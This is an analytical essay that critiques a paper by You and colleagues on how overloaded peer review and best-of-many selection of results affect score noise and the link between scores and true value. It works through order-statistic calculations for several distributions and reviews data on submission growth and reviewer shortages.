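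With σ = 0.25, the hazard rate rises up to a value that only about one attempt in 5,000 exceeds. The variance of the best result falls from 0.069 for one attempt to 0.051 for ten, 0.044 for 100 and 0.042 for 1,000, and is still only about 0.043 for 10,000. The tail is heavy for every σ, but a claimant who makes a few hundred attempts never reaches far enough into the tail for its heaviness to matter. Whether selection adds noise in a real field therefore depends on the shape of the distribution around the best result from the number of attempts people actually make, so a theorem about what happens as K goes to infinity may be of little use.

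### Gains that shift without spreading

A falling hazard rate is sufficient for the variance to grow, but not necessary. The exponential distribution has a constant hazard rate, and the variance of the best result still rises from 1 to 1.64. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021), an economics paper on what an evaluator can infer from selected data, gives the exact dividing line between rising and falling dispersion. The result has a short proof.

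Plot −ln(−ln F(x)) against x, where F(x) is again the probability that a single attempt scores at most x. For the best of K attempts, F(x) becomes F(x)^K, and

−ln(−ln F(x)^K) = −ln(−ln F(x)) − ln K

The plot for the best of K is therefore the original curve lowered by ln K. Each percentile has a fixed height on the plot, −0.83 for the 10th and 2.25 for the 90th, so we can read these percentiles for the best of K off the original curve at heights of −0.83 + ln K and 2.25 + ln K. If the curve gets steeper towards the top, the two points are closer together horizontally than before, and more attempts make the best result less variable. If it flattens out, they are further apart, and more attempts make the best result more variable.

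The curve steepens for normal gains. It flattens for exponential gains and for every distribution with a falling hazard rate, so the theorem of Khaledi and Kochar is a special case.

Only the Gumbel family has a straight line. In its simplest form, its distribution function is F(x) = exp(−e^(−x)). The best of K Gumbel gains has the same distribution as a single gain plus ln K. With 1,000 attempts, every percentile of the reported result is 6.9 higher than with one attempt, but the variance is still π²/6.

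Some curves steepen in one part and flatten in another. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen use the Laplace distribution as an example in early slides for *Strategic Sample Selection* (2017). Its tails are exponential on both sides of zero, and its curve steepens below zero and flattens above. The variance of the best result drops from 2 for one attempt to 1.41 for three, then climbs towards 1.64. The later article shows that symmetric distributions can never have a curve that flattens throughout. If luck helps and hurts equally often and by the same amounts, more attempts cannot widen the gap between every pair of percentiles at every step, though they may still increase the variance once K is large.

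According to the slides, an analyst could also use published results to judge, without knowing K, whether more attempts would spread the results out or bunch them together. This works because selection lowers the curve without bending it, so reported best results have the same kind of curve as the single attempts behind them. It also requires all claimants to have made the same number of attempts. For benchmark results, the analyst would also have to remove real differences in quality, which have their own distribution.

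### From a rising median to a rising variance

You and colleagues make their claim about variance in Proposition D.2 of the appendix. They assume Pareto gains with a minimum of x_min and an exponent α above 2. The median m of the best result is the value that it exceeds half the time, so F(m)^K = 1/2, and solving for m gives

m = x_min × (1 − 2^(−1/K))^(−1/α) ≈ x_min × (K ÷ ln 2)^(1/α)

The proposition is correct that the typical size of the best result therefore grows as K^(1/α). Its next claim, based on this growth, is that the spread of the best result also increases at least polynomially with K, and so does the resulting contribution to the variance of proxy error.

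That inference doesn't hold in general, because a median shows where the middle of a distribution is, not how wide the distribution is. The median of the best of K Gumbel gains rises by ln K, while the variance doesn't change. For normal gains, the median of the best result rises from zero with one attempt to about 3.2 with 1,000, while the variance falls by 88 per cent.

For Pareto gains the conclusion is nevertheless true, and one further step proves it. Set x_min to one and measure the best result in units of K^(1/α). Then

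P(best of K ≤ K^(1/α) × y) = (1 − 1 ÷ (K × y^α))^K ≈ exp(−y^(−α))

and the right-hand side doesn't contain K. For large K, the best result is thus approximately a random quantity with a fixed distribution, multiplied by K^(1/α). Multiplication stretches the median and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the variance grows as K^(2/α). This is what separates the Pareto case from the others, since extra attempts stretch the distribution of the best Pareto gain, whereas they merely shift the Gumbel one and both shift and compress the normal one.

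The same gap appears in the version of the model where K grows exponentially with overload. According to Corollary D.3, the variance can then grow exponentially too. Suppose claimants make one attempt when Λ is 1 and ten times as many for each further unit of Λ, so that the four rows of the table correspond to values of Λ from 1 to 4. If gains are Pareto with exponent 3, the variance rises from 0.75 to 84.5, growing at twice the exponential rate that the corollary gives for the median. The variance levels off if gains are exponential and falls if they are normal.

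The appendix's closing claim is that noise can grow quickly once attempts respond to pressure and claimants report only the best. This is true only because of the word "can". The normal column meets both conditions, but its noise shrinks, so the shape of the tail should be listed as a condition too, not only mentioned in the example.

Earlier in the argument, You and colleagues make a smaller assumption, that the variance of the whole proxy error is at least as large as the variance of the selected gain. This holds if the other sources of error are unrelated to the selected gain, because variances then add. It could fail if, for example, referees distrust spectacular results and mark them down. The referees' error would then partly cancel the claimant's luck, and the total error could vary less than the selected gain.

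### When some claimants search harder than others

All of this assumes that every claimant makes the same number of attempts, K. In the appendix, K depends only on verification pressure, so it is the same for everyone at any given time. If K differs between claimants, reports can become much more variable even when gains are normally distributed.

Suppose that half of the claimants make one attempt and half make 1,000. Reports average zero in the first group and 3.24 in the second, so the overall average is 1.62. The distance of any report from 1.62 consists of its distance from its own group's average and the distance of that average from 1.62. The first part averages zero within each group, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add:

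total variance = average variance within the groups + variance of the group averages

= (1 + 0.12) ÷ 2 + 1.62² ≈ 0.56 + 2.63 = 3.19

This is more than three times the variance when everyone makes one attempt, and about 26 times the variance when everyone makes 1,000. Most of it comes from the difference in how many attempts people make.

If a share p of claimants makes 1,000 attempts and the rest make one, the variance of the group averages is p × (1 − p) × 3.24², where 3.24 is the difference between the two averages.

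| Share of claimants making 1,000 attempts | Variance within groups | Variance of group averages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 per cent | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.86 |
| 50 per cent | 0.56 | 2.63 | 3.19 |
| 90 per cent | 0.21 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| All | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |

If one in ten claimants searches heavily, the total variance nearly doubles. It is highest when 46 per cent do, and falls below its starting value only when almost all do. If claimants took up heavy searching one after another, their reports would become more variable for a long time before they became more alike.

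The size of the effect also depends on how few attempts the less active group makes. If half of the claimants make 100 attempts and half make 1,000, the total variance is 0.29. If the less active half makes ten attempts instead, the variance is 0.96, slightly less than when everyone makes a single attempt. For normally distributed gains, mean inflation grows slowly with the number of attempts, so going from 100 to 1,000 raises the average report by only 0.73, compared with 1.54 for going from one to ten.

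Gumbel-distributed gains isolate the effect of unequal effort. The best of K attempts is ln K higher on average than a single attempt and just as variable, so the total variance of reports is π²/6 plus the variance of ln K across claimants. If half the claimants make one attempt and half make 1,000, the total variance is 13.6, of which 11.9 comes from differences in effort. Di Tillio and colleagues similarly note in their slides that, with Gumbel noise, selection does not harm an evaluator who knows K, but uncertainty about K does.

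With Pareto gains, unequal effort adds much less to the existing variance. If half of the claimants make one attempt and half make 1,000, and the exponent is 3, the average variance within the groups is 42.6 and the variance between the group averages is 36.3. The total of 79 is a little below the 84.5 when everyone makes 1,000 attempts. Gaming variance can therefore be high because luck is heavy-tailed, even if all claimants search equally hard, or because some claimants search far more than others, even if luck follows an ordinary bell curve.

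### Ceilings, shared errors and infinite variance

Many benchmarks have a maximum score, so gains on them can follow a Pareto distribution only up to a limit. A model that starts at 70 per cent can gain at most 30 points. Suppose that gains follow the Pareto distribution with exponent 3 and a minimum of one point, but scores above 100 count as 100. With 100 attempts, the variance of the best result is 12, compared with 18 if there were no ceiling. With 1,000 attempts it is 33 instead of 85, although fewer than 4 per cent of claimants reach the ceiling. The variance of a heavy-tailed quantity depends strongly on a few very large values, so an estimate of it can be badly wrong if those values are impossible in practice.

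With still more attempts, the benchmark's ceiling reduces the variance. It falls from about 40 at 3,000 attempts to about 30 at 10,000 and about 0.2 at 100,000, where more than 97 per cent of claimants report a perfect score. A Pareto tail may therefore describe moderate searches fairly well even on a benchmark with a ceiling, but the variance cannot keep growing, and it stops growing sooner on benchmarks that are already close to saturation.

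Errors that a claimant's attempts have in common limit the decline in the normal case. Selection cannot remove the shared part of a score. If the correlation between attempts is again c and a single score has a variance of one, then

variance of the best of K = c + (1 − c) × (variance of the best of K independent attempts)

With c = 0.5 and normal errors, the variance falls from 1 to 0.59 with 100 attempts and 0.56 with 1,000, and it cannot fall below 0.5. With c = 0.9, it hardly changes.

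A team usually tests its variants on the same questions, as in the arrangement that de la Pena and colleagues study. But if every team uses the same questions, some of the luck is common to all the teams. That shared luck moves every report in the same direction and adds nothing to the differences between them. The floor consists only of luck that one team's attempts share with each other but not with other teams' attempts, such as a base model that happens to suit the questions. The floor is fully present even when every team makes a single attempt, so selection does not create it.

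At the other extreme, when α is 2 or less, a single attempt has infinite variance, and so does the best of any number of attempts. This is because the first factor in the product for the average of G², 1 ÷ (1 − 2/α), grows without limit as α falls towards 2. Asking whether the variance grows with K then makes no sense, which is why You and colleagues require α to be above 2.

Percentiles can still measure the spread in this case. For α = 2, the distance between the lower and upper quartiles of the best result is 0.85 with one attempt, 10.1 with 100 and 32.1 with 1,000, so it grows roughly as the square root of K. Any finite list of reports also has a finite variance, but that variance depends mostly on the one or two largest results and can jump when another claimant gets lucky. A score with a ceiling cannot have infinite variance, so the problem arises only for proxies without a clear upper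 limit, such as citation counts.

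## Does scarce checking lead to more attempts?

Overload can add gaming variance through best-of-K selection only if claimants make more attempts when evaluators fall behind. You et al. give two reasons to expect this, but only one of them, sharper competition, is an effect of overload. The other, that attempts become easier to make, is a separate development that can raise both the number of attempts and the number of claims.

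Corollary D.3 of their appendix puts the assumption into a formula. For Λ above 1,

K = K₀ × e^(β(Λ − 1))

where K₀ is the number of attempts that claimants make while evaluators can keep up, and β measures how strongly claimants respond to overload. If gains follow a Pareto distribution with exponent α, the median of the best result is then about

x_min × (K₀ ÷ ln 2)^(1/α) × e^((β/α)(Λ − 1))

so the typical best result also grows exponentially with Λ, at a rate α times lower. If claimants make ten times as many attempts for each further unit of Λ, β is 2.3. With α = 3, each unit of Λ then multiplies the median by about 2.15.

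The formula can produce absurd numbers of attempts. One of the invented fields in the paper's citation example has a Λ of 10. If K₀ is 1 and β is 2.3, claimants in that field would make a billion attempts each. If β is 0.5, they would make 90. The appendix has no estimate of β.

### Dividing effort between substance and appearance

The main part of the paper does model how researchers respond to scarce checking, but the model is about how they divide their effort, and attempts don't appear in it. A researcher has one unit of effort and spends a share e on work that would survive a careful check. The rest goes into things like marginal benchmark tuning and polished presentation. The researcher's payoff is

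f(e) + (1 − q) × γ × (1 − e)

where f(e) is the return on substance, which rises with e but at a diminishing rate, and γ is the return on appearance when nobody checks. Moving a little effort from appearance to substance gains f′(e), the slope of f, and loses (1 − q)γ. Theorem 4.4 says that the researcher does best where the two are equal. If (1 − q)γ is at least f′(0), the return on the first bit of substantive work, the best choice is to do no substantive work at all.

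If f(e) = 2e − e², its slope is 2 − 2e, and the best share of effort to put into substance is 1 − (1 − q)γ/2, or zero if that is negative. With γ = 3, the researcher puts all effort into substance at Λ = 1, a quarter at Λ = 2, and none from Λ = 3 onwards. With γ = 1, the share is three quarters at Λ = 2 and never falls below half, however overloaded the evaluators are.

The difference arises because 1 − q can't exceed one, so overload can't raise the return on appearance above γ. You et al. call the collapse a mathematical inevitability if checking capacity stays fixed while the number of claims and γ both grow exponentially. They are right if f′(0) is finite, but the collapse is inevitable only because γ grows. Elsewhere they draw the same conclusion from the growing number of claims alone, which doesn't follow if γ is below f′(0).

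Theorem 4.4 gives some support to the assumption about K. If part of the effort spent on appearance goes into extra attempts, K will rise with Λ. But the paper's effort model gives the researcher only one unit of effort, which limits K unless attempts start to take less effort. Corollary D.3, however, sets no limit on K.

### How many attempts are worth making

You et al. don't derive K from a claimant's costs and benefits. A simple derivation, which is not in their paper, shows how a claimant might choose K.

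Let v be the value to the claimant of one more unit of reported gain, and c the cost of making and scoring one more attempt. Suppose that the gain is pure luck, so it pays only when evaluators don't check the claim, which happens with probability 1 − q. If gains are exponential with a mean of one, the K-th attempt raises the expected best result by 1/K, as with the light bulbs. The claimant keeps adding attempts until the expected benefit of another equals its cost:

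v × (1 − q) ÷ K = c, so K = v(1 − q)/c

If this is less than one, the claimant makes a single attempt. The same reasoning applies to other distributions, with a different expression for the extra gain. The table shows the approximate number of attempts when v is 1,000 times c.

| Verification pressure (Λ) | Unchecked share (1 − q) | Normal (standard deviation 1) | Exponential (mean 1) | Pareto (exponent 3, minimum 1) |
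|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 170 | 500 | 3,400 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 245 | 750 | 6,200 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 290 | 900 | 8,200 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 320 | 1,000 | 9,600 |

In the exponential case, the number of attempts K rises from 1 to 500 as Λ goes from 1 to 2, and further overload can at most double it. K grows quickly when evaluators first fall behind and then levels off, whereas in Corollary D.3 its growth keeps accelerating. A heavy tail makes a large search more worthwhile, but K still has a ceiling. In the Pareto case, K can rise to at most 2.8 times its value at Λ = 2.

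The number of attempts, K, keeps growing only if the cost per attempt, c, falls or the value of a unit of gain, v, rises. Halving c doubles K if gains are exponentially distributed and multiplies it by 2.8 if they are Pareto with exponent 3. K would grow exponentially with Λ only if v/c did too. At Λ = 10, a claimant with exponentially distributed gains would make a billion attempts at a cent each only if one unit of gain were worth about 11 million dollars.

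AI can lower c, though perhaps by less than the falling price of computation suggests, because someone or something still has to check the results. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites a survey of scientists who save time by using AI, in which 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. A benchmark with an automatic scorer avoids most of this work, so the largest searches probably happen on such benchmarks.

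The derivation assumes that the claimant fixes the number of attempts in advance. If gains are exponential, a claimant who looks at each result before deciding whether to continue makes the same number on average. When the best result so far is x, another attempt improves on it by e^(−x) on average, so it is worth making if v(1 − q)e^(−x) is greater than c. The claimant stops at the first result above ln(v(1 − q)/c), which takes v(1 − q)/c attempts on average.

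It matters more that the gain is pure luck. In most real searches some of the gain survives a check, and claimants then have a reason to search even when evaluators check everything. If a share s of any gain is real, the number of attempts becomes

K = v(1 − q + qs)/c

When s is one half, K is 500 at Λ = 1, 750 at Λ = 2 and 875 at Λ = 4. It can't exceed 1,000, so total overload only doubles the number of attempts made at Λ = 1. The formula also leaves out any penalty for failing a check, such as random audits might impose, and a penalty would reduce K further.

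### Bars and contests

A journal or conference may accept any result whose gain exceeds some bar, b, in which case the claimant has no reason to continue after clearing it. The average number of attempts needed is one divided by the probability that a single attempt exceeds b. This average is e^b for exponential gains with a mean of one, and b^α for Pareto gains with a minimum of one.

| Height of the bar (b) | Average attempts, exponential gains | Average attempts, Pareto gains (exponent 3) |
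|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 27 |
| 5 | 148 | 125 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 1,000 |

If overloaded referees rely more on the headline number and raise the bar as Λ rises, that could explain the exponential growth in K, the number of attempts, that Corollary D.3 assumes. The corollary also assumes Pareto gains, for which K grows only as the cube of the bar when α is 3, so the bar itself would have to rise exponentially with Λ. If gains were exponentially distributed instead, raising the bar by a fixed amount for each unit of Λ would be enough.

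Claimants also give up when the bar is too high. If acceptance is worth W, another attempt is worthwhile only if the average number of attempts needed is below W(1 − q)/c. With W/c at 1,000 and Λ at 2, the limit is 500 attempts, which corresponds to a bar of 6.2 for exponential gains and 7.9 for Pareto gains. Claimants make more attempts as the bar rises towards that height, but above it they do best not to search for a lucky result at all.

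The argument that overload sharpens competition also depends on what competition means. Suppose that n equally able claimants compete for one prize worth W, the highest score wins, and nobody checks. If all attempts are equally good, each has the same chance of being the best overall, whatever the distribution of gains. A claimant who makes K attempts while the others make S in total therefore wins with probability K/(K + S), and one more attempt adds about S/(K + S)² to that probability. When everyone searches equally hard, S is (n − 1)K, and setting the value of another attempt equal to its cost gives

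K = (W/c) × (n − 1)/n²

With W/c at 1,000, each claimant makes 250 attempts if there are two of them, 90 if there are ten, and about ten if there are a hundred. Each makes fewer attempts when there are more rivals because a given effort is less likely to win. The total still rises, from 500 to 900 to 990, so the winning score contains more luck. Competition does increase each claimant's effort if it makes the prize more valuable, for instance when jobs come to depend on a single publication.

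### Evidence of overload

There is good evidence that submissions are growing quickly. Achim gives figures for two large publishers and for arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without peer review.

| Organisation | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 3.5 million | more than 4.2 million | about 20 per cent |
| Springer Nature | not given | 3.1 million | more than 30 per cent |
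| arXiv | 248,823 | 284,486 | 14.3 per cent |

For comparison, Achim cites an estimate that the number of scientific publications grew by about 4 to 6 per cent a year over much of the twentieth century. The comparison is rough because the estimate is for publications rather than submissions, and a publisher counts a manuscript again when its authors resubmit it to another of the publisher's journals.

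Reviewers have also become harder to recruit. Across six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56 per cent in 2003 to 37 per cent in 2015, according to a study that Achim cites. This decline began long before language models could write papers. On ScholarOne, a system that journals use to handle manuscripts, the share of invitations that reviewers accepted fell from 43 per cent in 2018 to 22 per cent in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). Silverchair, the company behind ScholarOne, reports that editors now need an average of 4.5 invitations to secure one review, nearly twice as many as in 2018.

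The halved acceptance rate on its own exaggerates the shortage of reviews, because the number of invitations more than doubled over the period. If it had exactly doubled, 43 acceptances out of 100 invitations would have become 44 out of 200. It grew by somewhat more, so the total supply of reviews probably rose a little. But the pool of reviewers grew by 54 per cent, so acceptances per reviewer fell by about a third, and reviewing capacity seems to have grown much more slowly than the pool.

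Language models account for part of the recent growth in submissions. Achim cites an estimate by Kusumegi and colleagues that researchers who adopt them produce 24 to 89 per cent more manuscripts, depending on the field and the researcher. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that submissions to one management journal have risen 42 per cent since the launch of ChatGPT, mainly because of AI-generated text of lower quality than human writing. The editors reject most AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers, so the reviewers' workload has presumably grown by less than 42 per cent.

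Growth in submissions can even leave each reviewer's workload roughly unchanged. *Science Utopia?* (2026) simulates a research community using language models as researchers. When submissions grew only because more researchers joined, the number of reviews per active reviewer stayed close to the baseline (2.07 against 2.25 in year ten), since the newcomers also reviewed. Similar growth affected reviewers very differently when it came from rejected manuscripts being resubmitted. The first result depends on new researchers reviewing as much as established ones, but it illustrates why a rise in R needn't mean a rise in Λ.

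These figures all measure components of Λ, and none measures the number of attempts. A team that tries 100 prompts and submits one paper adds one submission, as does a team that tries a single prompt. Submissions could even grow while K falls. A laboratory that can afford 1,000 training runs a year might use 100 runs for each of ten papers, or 20 runs for each of 50. If AI makes papers easier to write but doesn't make models easier to train, the second plan becomes more attractive, and reviewers then receive five times as many papers, each selected from fewer runs.

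You and colleagues suggest estimating the R in their model from submission counts, capacity from reviewers' time, and the variance of proxy error from how much results change across random seeds or in standardised audits. They don't propose counting attempts. They also suggest treating the arrival of language models as a natural experiment, because the number of claims may have grown faster than capacity. But language models also make attempts easier, so a rise in K after their arrival wouldn't show that overload had caused it. A better test would compare venues that start rerunning submitted code with similar venues that don't, and count the runs in authors' experiment logs before and after the change.

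### Submitting the same paper again

The link between poor checking and repeated attempts is easier to see when papers are resubmitted. If one committee rejects a paper, its authors can send it to another, and their list of publications will show only the acceptance. A weak paper with a 20 per cent chance at each committee has a 67 per cent chance of acceptance within five submissions, if the decisions are independent. Resubmission selects for lucky referee decisions in the same way that reporting the best of many runs selects for lucky benchmark scores.

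Resubmitting an unchanged paper would be pointless if reviewers made no mistakes and all committees applied the same standard. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023) models authors, conferences and reviewers together, and concludes that reviewer inaccuracy increases resubmission and therefore the review load at a given level of conference quality. More prestigious conferences and more patient authors have the same effect. The paper compares its theoretical results with simulations that use parameters estimated from real data. The result is a model's prediction, but the model derives the link between poor evaluation and additional attempts, whereas the appendix on best-of-K selection only assumes it.

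Resubmission also adds to the overload that encouraged it, which can lead to more resubmission. An author who submits the weak paper up to five times will use 3.4 rounds of review on average. Trying 100 prompts privately without reporting them takes up no reviewer time, so it does not add to the overload.

The same loop can start with papers that would otherwise never have been submitted. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) describes how additional submissions strain reviewers and make their decisions less accurate, which encourages further submissions. Less accurate reviewing encourages them because it gives weak papers a better chance of acceptance. Suppose a paper's quality is one point below the acceptance bar and reviewers' errors follow a bell curve. If the errors have a standard deviation of half a point, the paper has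 about a 2 per cent chance of acceptance. If the standard deviation is one point, the chance is about 16 per cent. An author who thinks submitting is worth the effort only when the chance is above 10 per cent would submit only in the second case. Each extra submission adds to the load, and if a greater load makes reviewers less accurate, even weaker papers become worth submitting.

*Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) describes the same cycle and examines whether researchers could break it by voluntarily submitting fewer papers. It finds that if review quality depends strongly enough on workload, science gains even from losing a few papers at random, because decisions on the remaining ones become more accurate.

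These feedback models are good reason to expect Λ to rise once reviewers fall behind. They are much less informative about the K in the appendix, the number of variants that a team tries and never reports, because an author who decides to submit a weak paper adds a claim but may have made only one attempt.

### Cheap production and the supply of reviewers

In Achim's model, making research easier to produce can also harm checking, even when neither submissions nor attempts increase. The model has a fixed number of researchers, who know how good their work is, and an editor, who doesn't. Each researcher chooses a project's scope, or roughly how ambitious it is, and the editor decides in advance how thoroughly reviewers will examine work of each scope.

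The editor can use a project's scope to tell strong researchers from weak ones as long as ambitious projects take much more effort. Suppose a weak researcher would gain a benefit worth six units of effort from having a project treated like a strong researcher's, but the larger project would take eight more units to produce. The weak researcher will then stay with the smaller project. If AI halves the effort needed for both projects, the larger one takes only four more units, and the weak researcher benefits from imitating the strong one. The editor can respond by demanding still more ambitious projects from strong researchers, but these take longer to review. The editor can also make imitation less rewarding by giving strong work less scrutiny and weak work more, although an hour of review establishes more knowledge when spent on strong work.

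Achim proves that no finite amount of reviewers' time can preserve a fixed advantage for the strong assignment as production costs go to zero. The editor must therefore narrow the differences or treat some researchers alike. Once production costs are low enough, reviewers establish no more knowledge in a given amount of time than before, and possibly less, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions.

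Reviewers in the model are volunteers who offer more time when an average hour of reviewing contributes more to science. When that contribution falls, they offer less time, which makes the loss larger. If the burden of reviewing is quadratic in the time spent, and 1 per cent more reviewing time would raise verified knowledge by 0.5 per cent, this response makes a small loss a third larger. The decline can stop if the editor ends up treating everyone alike, but under further conditions it continues indefinitely. If the editor could see the quality of each project directly, making projects easier to produce would never reduce reviewing time or verified knowledge.

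The model is purely theoretical, and it doesn't estimate how easy production must become before the decline begins. It also assumes that AI leaves the effort of reviewing unchanged, and Achim shows that better checking tools would raise, or at least not lower, both reviewing time and verified knowledge. Some evidence supports the premise that visible signs of effort have become less informative. Kusumegi and colleagues, whom Achim cites, found that more sophisticated writing goes with lower publication success among manuscripts written with the help of language models, the reverse of the pattern among human-written ones. This evidence is about polished writing, though, rather than ambitious scope.

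Easier production could therefore drive reviewers away, which raises Λ, and also encourage more attempts, which raises K. A field would then have both overloaded reviewers and heavy searching, but the overload would not have caused the searching. Recruiting more reviewers might do little to reduce it. In the example with exponential gains and v/c at 1,000, doubling the checking capacity lowers Λ from 8 to 4 but reduces the number of attempts only from 875 to 750.

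## What happens to the link between scores and true value

Extra reviewers may not reduce the number of attempts much, but they can still make scores more reliable, because a proper check removes the luck from a claim's score. If Λ falls from 8 to 4 and proxy errors vary as much as true value does, the correlation between scores and true value rises from 0.75 to 0.80. These figures follow from Theorem 4.1 of You et al., which gives the correlation in terms of the verification rate q and the noise-to-signal ratio r.

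### Deriving the correlation

In the model, a claim receives the score

S = T + (1 − q)Δ

where T is the true value and Δ the proxy error. Truth-coupling, ρ, is the covariance of S and T divided by the product of their standard deviations. Because the model treats Δ and T as independent, their covariance is zero, so

covariance of S and T = Var(T)

Var(S) = Var(T) + (1 − q)² × Var(Δ)

The square appears because multiplying a variable by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant. Substituting both results into the definition of ρ, dividing through by Var(T) and writing r for Var(Δ)/Var(T) gives

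ρ = (1 + (1 − q)² r)^(−1/2)

If evaluators check every claim, ρ is 1 however noisy the proxy is. If they check nothing, ρ is 1/√(1 + r).

Overload lowers q, and it may also raise r if claimants respond by searching more and the extra searching makes their gains more variable. The first effect is limited because 1 − q can't exceed one. With r = 1, ρ never falls below 0.71, even if evaluators check nothing. The second effect has no such limit. You et al. give reinforcement learning as an example of a field with a large r, since its results depend heavily on random seeds and implementation details. Reviewers in such a field who don't have time to rerun experiments end up choosing among results that were partly luck.

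The paper describes the move from reliable to unreliable scores as a phase transition, but in the formula ρ declines smoothly from 1 once Λ passes 1.

### The whole chain in numbers

Suppose again that claimants make one attempt when Λ is 1, and that each further unit of Λ multiplies the number of attempts by ten. Suppose also that luck in the reported gain is the only source of proxy error, and that with a single attempt this luck varies as much as true value does, so r starts at 1.

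When Λ = 3, evaluators check a third of the claims, so (1 − q)² = 4/9. If gains follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 3, the best of 100 has a variance of 18.2, compared with 0.75 for a single gain, which raises r to 24.3. Multiplying r by 4/9 gives 10.8, so ρ = 1/√(1 + 10.8) ≈ 0.29. The other values are calculated the same way.

| Λ | Attempts (K) | ρ if everyone still makes one attempt | ρ, normal gains | ρ, exponential gains | ρ, Pareto gains |
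|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

Most of the decline in the Pareto column comes from r. Between Λ = 2 and Λ = 4, (1 − q)² grows by a factor of 2.25 and r by a factor of 22. A few claimants find gains so large that they obscure the differences in true value.

When gains are normally distributed, reporting the best of many attempts makes claimants' luck more alike, so true differences stand out more clearly than if everyone had made one attempt.

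Suppose that true value is normally distributed and an evaluator compares two random claims at Λ = 4. Given these correlations, the claim with the higher score is the better one about 80 per cent of the time if everyone makes one attempt with normal gains. With 1,000 attempts each, it is the better one 92 per cent of the time for normal gains and 59 per cent for Pareto gains. Choosing at random would be right 50 per cent of the time.

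Other sources of error would bring the columns closer together. If half of the initial error variance came from differences between referees, which searching doesn't affect, the last row would have 0.87 for normal gains and 0.17 for Pareto gains.

The formula also omits mean inflation. The omission is harmless to rankings only if the inflation is the same for every claim, which is doubtful when evaluators check only some claims.

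### Some claims checked, others not

The paper's assumption and its equation describe different procedures. According to the assumption, reviewers check a claim with probability q and then score it on its true value, and otherwise they give it T + Δ. The equation takes a weighted average of these two scores, so every claim keeps a fraction 1 − q of its error. But if reviewers either check a claim or don't, a checked claim has no error and an unchecked one has all of it. A share 1 − q of the claims then has error variance Var(Δ) and the rest have none, so the average is (1 − q) × Var(Δ), without the square:

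ρ = (1 + (1 − q) r)^(−1/2)

With q = 0.5 and r = 1, this gives ρ = 0.82, compared with 0.89 from the published formula. The gap can be much wider when evaluators check most claims but the remaining errors are large. With q = 0.9 and r = 100, ρ is 0.30, while the published formula gives 0.71.

The published formula would be right if reviewers partly checked every claim and removed the same share of each error. It would also be right for the average of many scores for the same paper, if each score had a new chance of being checked. But as a footnote in the paper points out, a venue decides once per paper, so proxy noise doesn't average out. The luck of whether anyone checks a given paper doesn't average out either.

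Mean inflation also matters again when checking is all-or-nothing. A check removes a claim's inflation, but unchecked claims keep theirs unless evaluators know how hard claimants searched and subtract the expected gain. Without this correction, the error variance grows by q(1 − q)m², where m is the mean inflation. This is the variance of a quantity that equals m for unchecked claims and zero for checked ones. The table shows ρ with and without the correction.

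| Λ | Attempts (K) | One attempt each | Normal, corrected | Normal, uncorrected | Pareto, corrected | Pareto, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Without the correction, searching makes scores less reliable even if gains are normal. At Λ = 4, unchecked claims score 3.24 points higher on average than checked claims of the same quality, so evaluators in effect penalise whatever they check. The reassuring result for normal gains holds only if evaluators know roughly how much everyone searched.

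Evaluators who remember which claims they checked can do considerably better than the formula suggests, because it assumes that they take unchecked scores at face value. They could instead divide each unchecked score, measured from the average, by 1 + r. The correlation then becomes

ρ = √(q + (1 − q)/(1 + r))

With 1,000 Pareto attempts at Λ = 4, this raises ρ from 0.11 to 0.51. It does require a decent estimate of r.

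The averaging also affects the paper's theorem about highly cited work. In the milder of its two invented fields, where r is 5, the expected true value was 4/9 of the citation score, whatever the score. If each claim is either checked or not, that fraction depends on the score. Almost all papers with very high scores are unchecked, and their expected true value is only 1/6 of the score. Checking a random half of the papers therefore gives little protection to a reader who looks only at the scores of the most cited papers and can't tell which were checked.

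### When error depends on quality

The derivation also assumes that a claim's error is unrelated to its quality. This assumption fails if weaker teams search harder to make up for weaker ideas, or if stronger teams have the resources for more attempts. The table shows how much this matters when half of all claims have a true value of 1 and half have −1, gains are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, and Λ is 4. It uses the paper's averaged score again so that its figures can be compared with those in the first table.

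| Who makes 1,000 attempts (the rest make one) | ρ |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.80 |
| Everyone | 0.97 |
| A random half | 0.60 |
| The better half | 0.97 |
| The worse half | −0.36 |

If the worse half searches, its scores rise by 2.43 on average, more than the true gap of 2. ρ is then negative, which cannot happen under independence, and evaluators would do better to prefer low scores. If the better half searches, the average score gap grows from 2 to 4.4. Evaluators can then tell good claims from bad ones more easily, but they will greatly overestimate the difference.

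More attempts by well-funded teams therefore don't distort the ranking if funding closely follows quality. If funding is unrelated to quality, the third row applies, and scores depend partly on budgets.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) presents a related economic model in which people differ both in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can game the measure. As the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural behaviour. Letting more observers see the actions can also make those actions less informative to the existing observers. By analogy, a benchmark might become less useful to researchers once investors start following it.

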